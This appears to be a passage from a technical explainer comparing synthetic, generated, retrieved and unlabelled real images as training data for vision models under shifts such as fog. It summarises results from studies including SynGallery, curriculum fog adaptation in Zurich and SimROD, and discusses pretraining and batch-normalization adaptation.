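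Simulated images can be better training data than real ones. *SynGallery* (2026) compares catalogue photographs of paintings with rendered views of the same paintings hanging in a gallery. A recognition network trained on 12,403 images of either kind scored 67.2 with the photographs and 73.5 with the renders. The renders probably helped more because they show paintings more as visitors see them, from several angles and in a room. The catalogue photographs are real but were taken in the wrong conditions, like clear daylight photographs used to train a model for fog.

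### Generated images and the photographs behind them

A diffusion model can add snow to a street because its training data included photographs of snow. A developer might get better results by finding those photographs and training on them directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues tested this idea on five image-classification tasks in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024). They generated training images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images that the generator was trained on. They then fine-tuned a CLIP network on each set.

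At equal sizes, the retrieved images always matched or beat the generated ones. The largest difference was in recognising types of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the network worse.

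Part of the problem was incorrect detail, such as an Airbus with the wrong number of engines. To separate this from subtler artefacts, Geng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to edit the retrieved photographs at different strengths. On aircraft, even the weakest edit lowered accuracy. On ImageNet's broader categories, accuracy hardly changed until the edit was fairly strong. In both cases, photographs edited at medium strength were still better training data than images generated from scratch. This is fairly encouraging for developers who edit summer photographs into winter ones, except where the task depends on small details such as the faces of road signs.

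Retrieval also suits classification better than it suits driving. A caption that mentions an Airbus A320 provides the label, but a photograph captioned "foggy street" has no pixel labels, and drawing them by hand would take hours. A labelled photograph edited to add fog keeps its original labels. Geng and colleagues did not test robustness to distribution shift, and they point out that retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data is private.

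Better generators have not solved the problem. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) used each of 13 models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompts were plain class names, classifiers trained on images from newer models were less accurate, although those images look better and follow prompts more closely. The researchers attribute this mainly to a loss of variety, because the newer models' images cover less of the real variation (premise 4). Detailed captions helped, but the researchers wrote them from real photographs of each class, which a developer may not have. Editing existing photographs should lose less variety, since each photograph already shows a different scene.

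At least one result goes the other way. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a way of generating fewer, better-chosen images. Classifiers trained on them beat classifiers trained on real photographs by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and on a set of sketches. As with the result on paintings, the real training images mostly lacked the conditions being tested.

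### Unlabelled photographs of real fog

A camera on a car can record thousands of foggy photographs in a few drives, but labelling them is expensive. Unlabelled photographs can be used to train an image translator such as CycleGAN. In *Vision in adverse weather* (2022), a paper on autonomous racing, training on translated night images raised detection scores on real night images by an average of 32 percentage points across several detectors. Training on translated images with droplets on the lens was less reliable, and slightly lowered the scores of two of the five detectors on real droplet images.

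A network can also train on the foggy photographs themselves if another network predicts the labels. The difficulty is that a network trained in clear weather predicts poorly in dense fog. Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, get round this by approaching dense fog gradually. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, extended the method, which in its two-stage form works as follows:

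1. Add simulated fog of several densities to Cityscapes photographs, and train a small network to estimate the density from the image.
2. Use that network to sort 3,808 unlabelled photographs of real fog in and around Zurich, and select 1,556 with light fog.
3. Train a segmentation network (RefineNet) on light simulated fog, with a visibility of about 600 m.
4. Run it on the 1,556 real photographs and keep its predictions as labels.
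5. Train it further on those photographs together with denser simulated fog, with a visibility of about 300 m.

The last step minimises

$$\sum_{\text{simulated}} \ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{real}} \ell(f(x), \hat y)$$

where *y* is a human label, *ŷ* is a predicted one and λ sets the weight of the real photographs. The simulated images have accurate labels and the right density but contain artefacts. The real ones have the uneven structure of natural fog, but it is too thin and some of the labels are wrong. The hope is that each makes up for the faults of the other.

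A three-stage version starts with mist, then moves to light fog. The fullest version also thickens the fog in the real photographs. The table gives mIoU on three sets of real images, two of them very small.

| Training after clear weather | Dense fog in Zurich (40 images) | Dense part of Foggy Driving (21) | All of Foggy Driving (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 35.8 | 44.3 |
| Simulated fog only | 36.3 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
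| Real light fog only, with predicted labels | 38.9 | 36.6 | 46.0 |
| Both, in two stages | 42.9 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Both, in three stages | 43.7 | 40.6 | 48.9 |
| Three stages, with real fog thickened | 46.8 | 43.0 | 49.8 |

In Zurich, training on simulated fog alone added 1.7 points and training on real fog alone added 4.3, but combining them in two stages added 8.3. Simulation may therefore be more useful to developers who also have real photographs.

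Real fog may explain only part of the 6.6-point gain. The unlabelled photographs came from the same area and camera as the 40 test images, although the researchers removed any that showed similar scenes. On Foggy Driving, whose images come from other cameras, adding real photographs to the simulated ones gained 2.2 points. The earlier Foggy Cityscapes study reached 49.7 on that test with the same type of network and no real fog, by adding simulated fog to 20,000 more clear photographs. For driving outside Zurich, simulating fog on more clear photographs might help as much as adding real fog.

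The thickening step is surprisingly crude. The Zurich photographs have no distance measurements, so Dai and colleagues treat the transmission as constant across the image. If it is *t*_l in the original and *t*_d at the desired density, each pixel *I* becomes

$$I' = \frac{t_d}{t_l}\, I + \left(1 - \frac{t_d}{t_l}\right) L$$

with *L* the brightness of the fog. This is the even grey overlay that makes such poor fog on a clear photograph. Here it raised the Zurich score by 3.1 points, perhaps because the photographs already contained real fog that hid distant objects more than near ones.

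Unlabelled photographs don't always help. With the same data, a domain-adaptation method that trains a network to make simulated and real images hard to tell apart scored 25.0 in Zurich, almost ten points below the network with no fog training.

### Unlabelled images for object detection

*SimROD* (Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to detectors. It first adapts a large "teacher" network, which then labels the target images for the smaller network the developer wants to deploy. During training, the method combines crops from four images into a two-by-two collage. Each collage includes at least one labelled source image, so it always contains some correct labels.

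The reported share of the gap closed uses a detector trained on labelled target images as its reference. The table shows average precision on two detection datasets with the 15 standard simulated corruptions.

| Method | Pascal-C | Share of the gap closed | Cityscapes-C | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 53.8 | – | 11.5 | – |
| DeepAugment | 64.9 | 44% | 14.8 | 27% |
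| SimROD | 75.4 | 87% | 18.0 | 54% |
| Labelled target images | 78.7 | 100% | 23.5 | 100% |

SimROD was trained on images with the same corruptions as the test images, while DeepAugment is a generic scheme, so SimROD's large lead here exaggerates its advantage over augmentation. A developer who had the program that made those corruptions would apply it to labelled photographs. The last row shows roughly how well that would work, so a perfect simulator would beat SimROD on both datasets.

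The method is more useful when nobody has such a program. Ramamonjison and colleagues also adapted a car detector from rendered street scenes to real Cityscapes photographs. Average precision rose from 33.6 to 44.7, closing 73% of the gap to the 48.8 reached with labelled photographs. Without the larger teacher, the small network closed only 34% of the gap. A good teacher might improve other methods too, so the comparison with them is not entirely fair.

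### Large-scale pretraining

Gao and colleagues repeated two of their experiments with a large version of the pretrained network CLIP. The results differ a good deal from those for smaller networks:

| Test on new domains | Small network | With targeted augmentation | CLIP | With targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 65.2 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 30.2 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 45.5 |

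CLIP without targeted augmentation did better than the small networks with it, so on these tasks a developer would gain more from changing the network than from designing an augmentation. Varying the dyes still cut CLIP's error in the new hospital by more than a quarter, from 4.0% to 2.9%. On wildlife photographs, CLIP scored 55.6 at familiar cameras and 12 points lower at new ones, despite its pretraining. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds closed only 2 points of that gap.

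The obvious explanation is that broad pretraining already includes much of the variation that a developer would otherwise have to simulate, though this is less certain for fog. Dai and colleagues looked through Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset designed to include bad weather, and found about 10 foggy images among 25,000. At the same rate, two billion images would include about 800,000 with fog, but most web images are not street scenes, so the true number could be very different.

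A network also may not make good use of everything in its pretraining data. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network that had been pretrained on LAION-2B, the same collection from which they retrieved the aircraft images. Training it again on those 139,000 images, this time specifically for the task, still raised accuracy by nearly 18 points. A network whose pretraining data included plenty of fog may likewise improve when trained on labelled images of foggy streets, simulated or real. The hospital and wildlife experiments do not measure how much it would improve, since neither involved weather.

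### Updating normalization statistics

A model can also adapt after training, with very little computation. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each internal feature *x* to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation over the training images. (The layer then applies a learned scale and offset.) The simplest form of adaptation replaces μ and σ with values measured on recent images from the target conditions, and needs no labels.

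Suppose a feature that responds to edges averages 5 in clear weather, with a standard deviation of 2. The outline of a car gives 7, which the layer normalizes to 1. In fog, the average falls to 3.5 and the standard deviation to 0.8, and the same outline gives 4.3. With the clear-weather statistics, the layer normalizes this to −0.35, as if the edge were weaker than usual. With the fog statistics, the result is 1 again.

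This correction works best when a condition changes the whole image in the same way, as dim light or a new scanner does. It can't fully correct for fog, because it adjusts near and distant objects with the same pair of numbers. It also needs a representative sample of images. If the recent ones all show an empty motorway, the new statistics will reflect the motorway as much as the fog. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, have no stored statistics of this kind.

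In the SimROD experiments, adapting only the normalization layers scored 64.6 on Pascal-C, about the same as DeepAugment (64.9) and far below training on labelled images with the right corruptions (78.7). An accurate simulation would therefore probably help more than adapting these layers. Adapting them works better when the developer did not simulate the condition or simulated it poorly.

### Choosing a remedy

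Simulation has few good alternatives for rare or dangerous conditions. Nobody can photograph hundreds of children running into the road in dense fog, and a web image search wouldn't find many such pictures. The few real examples are probably more useful for testing than for training, since without them the developer can't tell whether the simulation works.

If target images are easy to collect, as in a city with frequent fog or a hospital with a new scanner, the developer should collect them even without labels. The Zurich results suggest combining them with simulated images that have accurate labels. Labelling a few hundred target images is also worth considering before spending months on a better simulator, although the time required depends on the task. In a hundred hours, annotators can label every pixel in about 30 street scenes, or draw boxes around the cars in far more.

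Some shifts have no good simulator. No filter turns a Mexican shopfront into a French one, and a generative model might get the details wrong, as Stable Diffusion did with aircraft engines. Real photographs are the better choice for these shifts, whether the developer collects them, retrieves them from the web or uses a larger network to label them. The developer should check predicted labels against a few human ones, because if the larger network consistently mistakes French pharmacies for cafés, the model trained on its labels will learn the same error.
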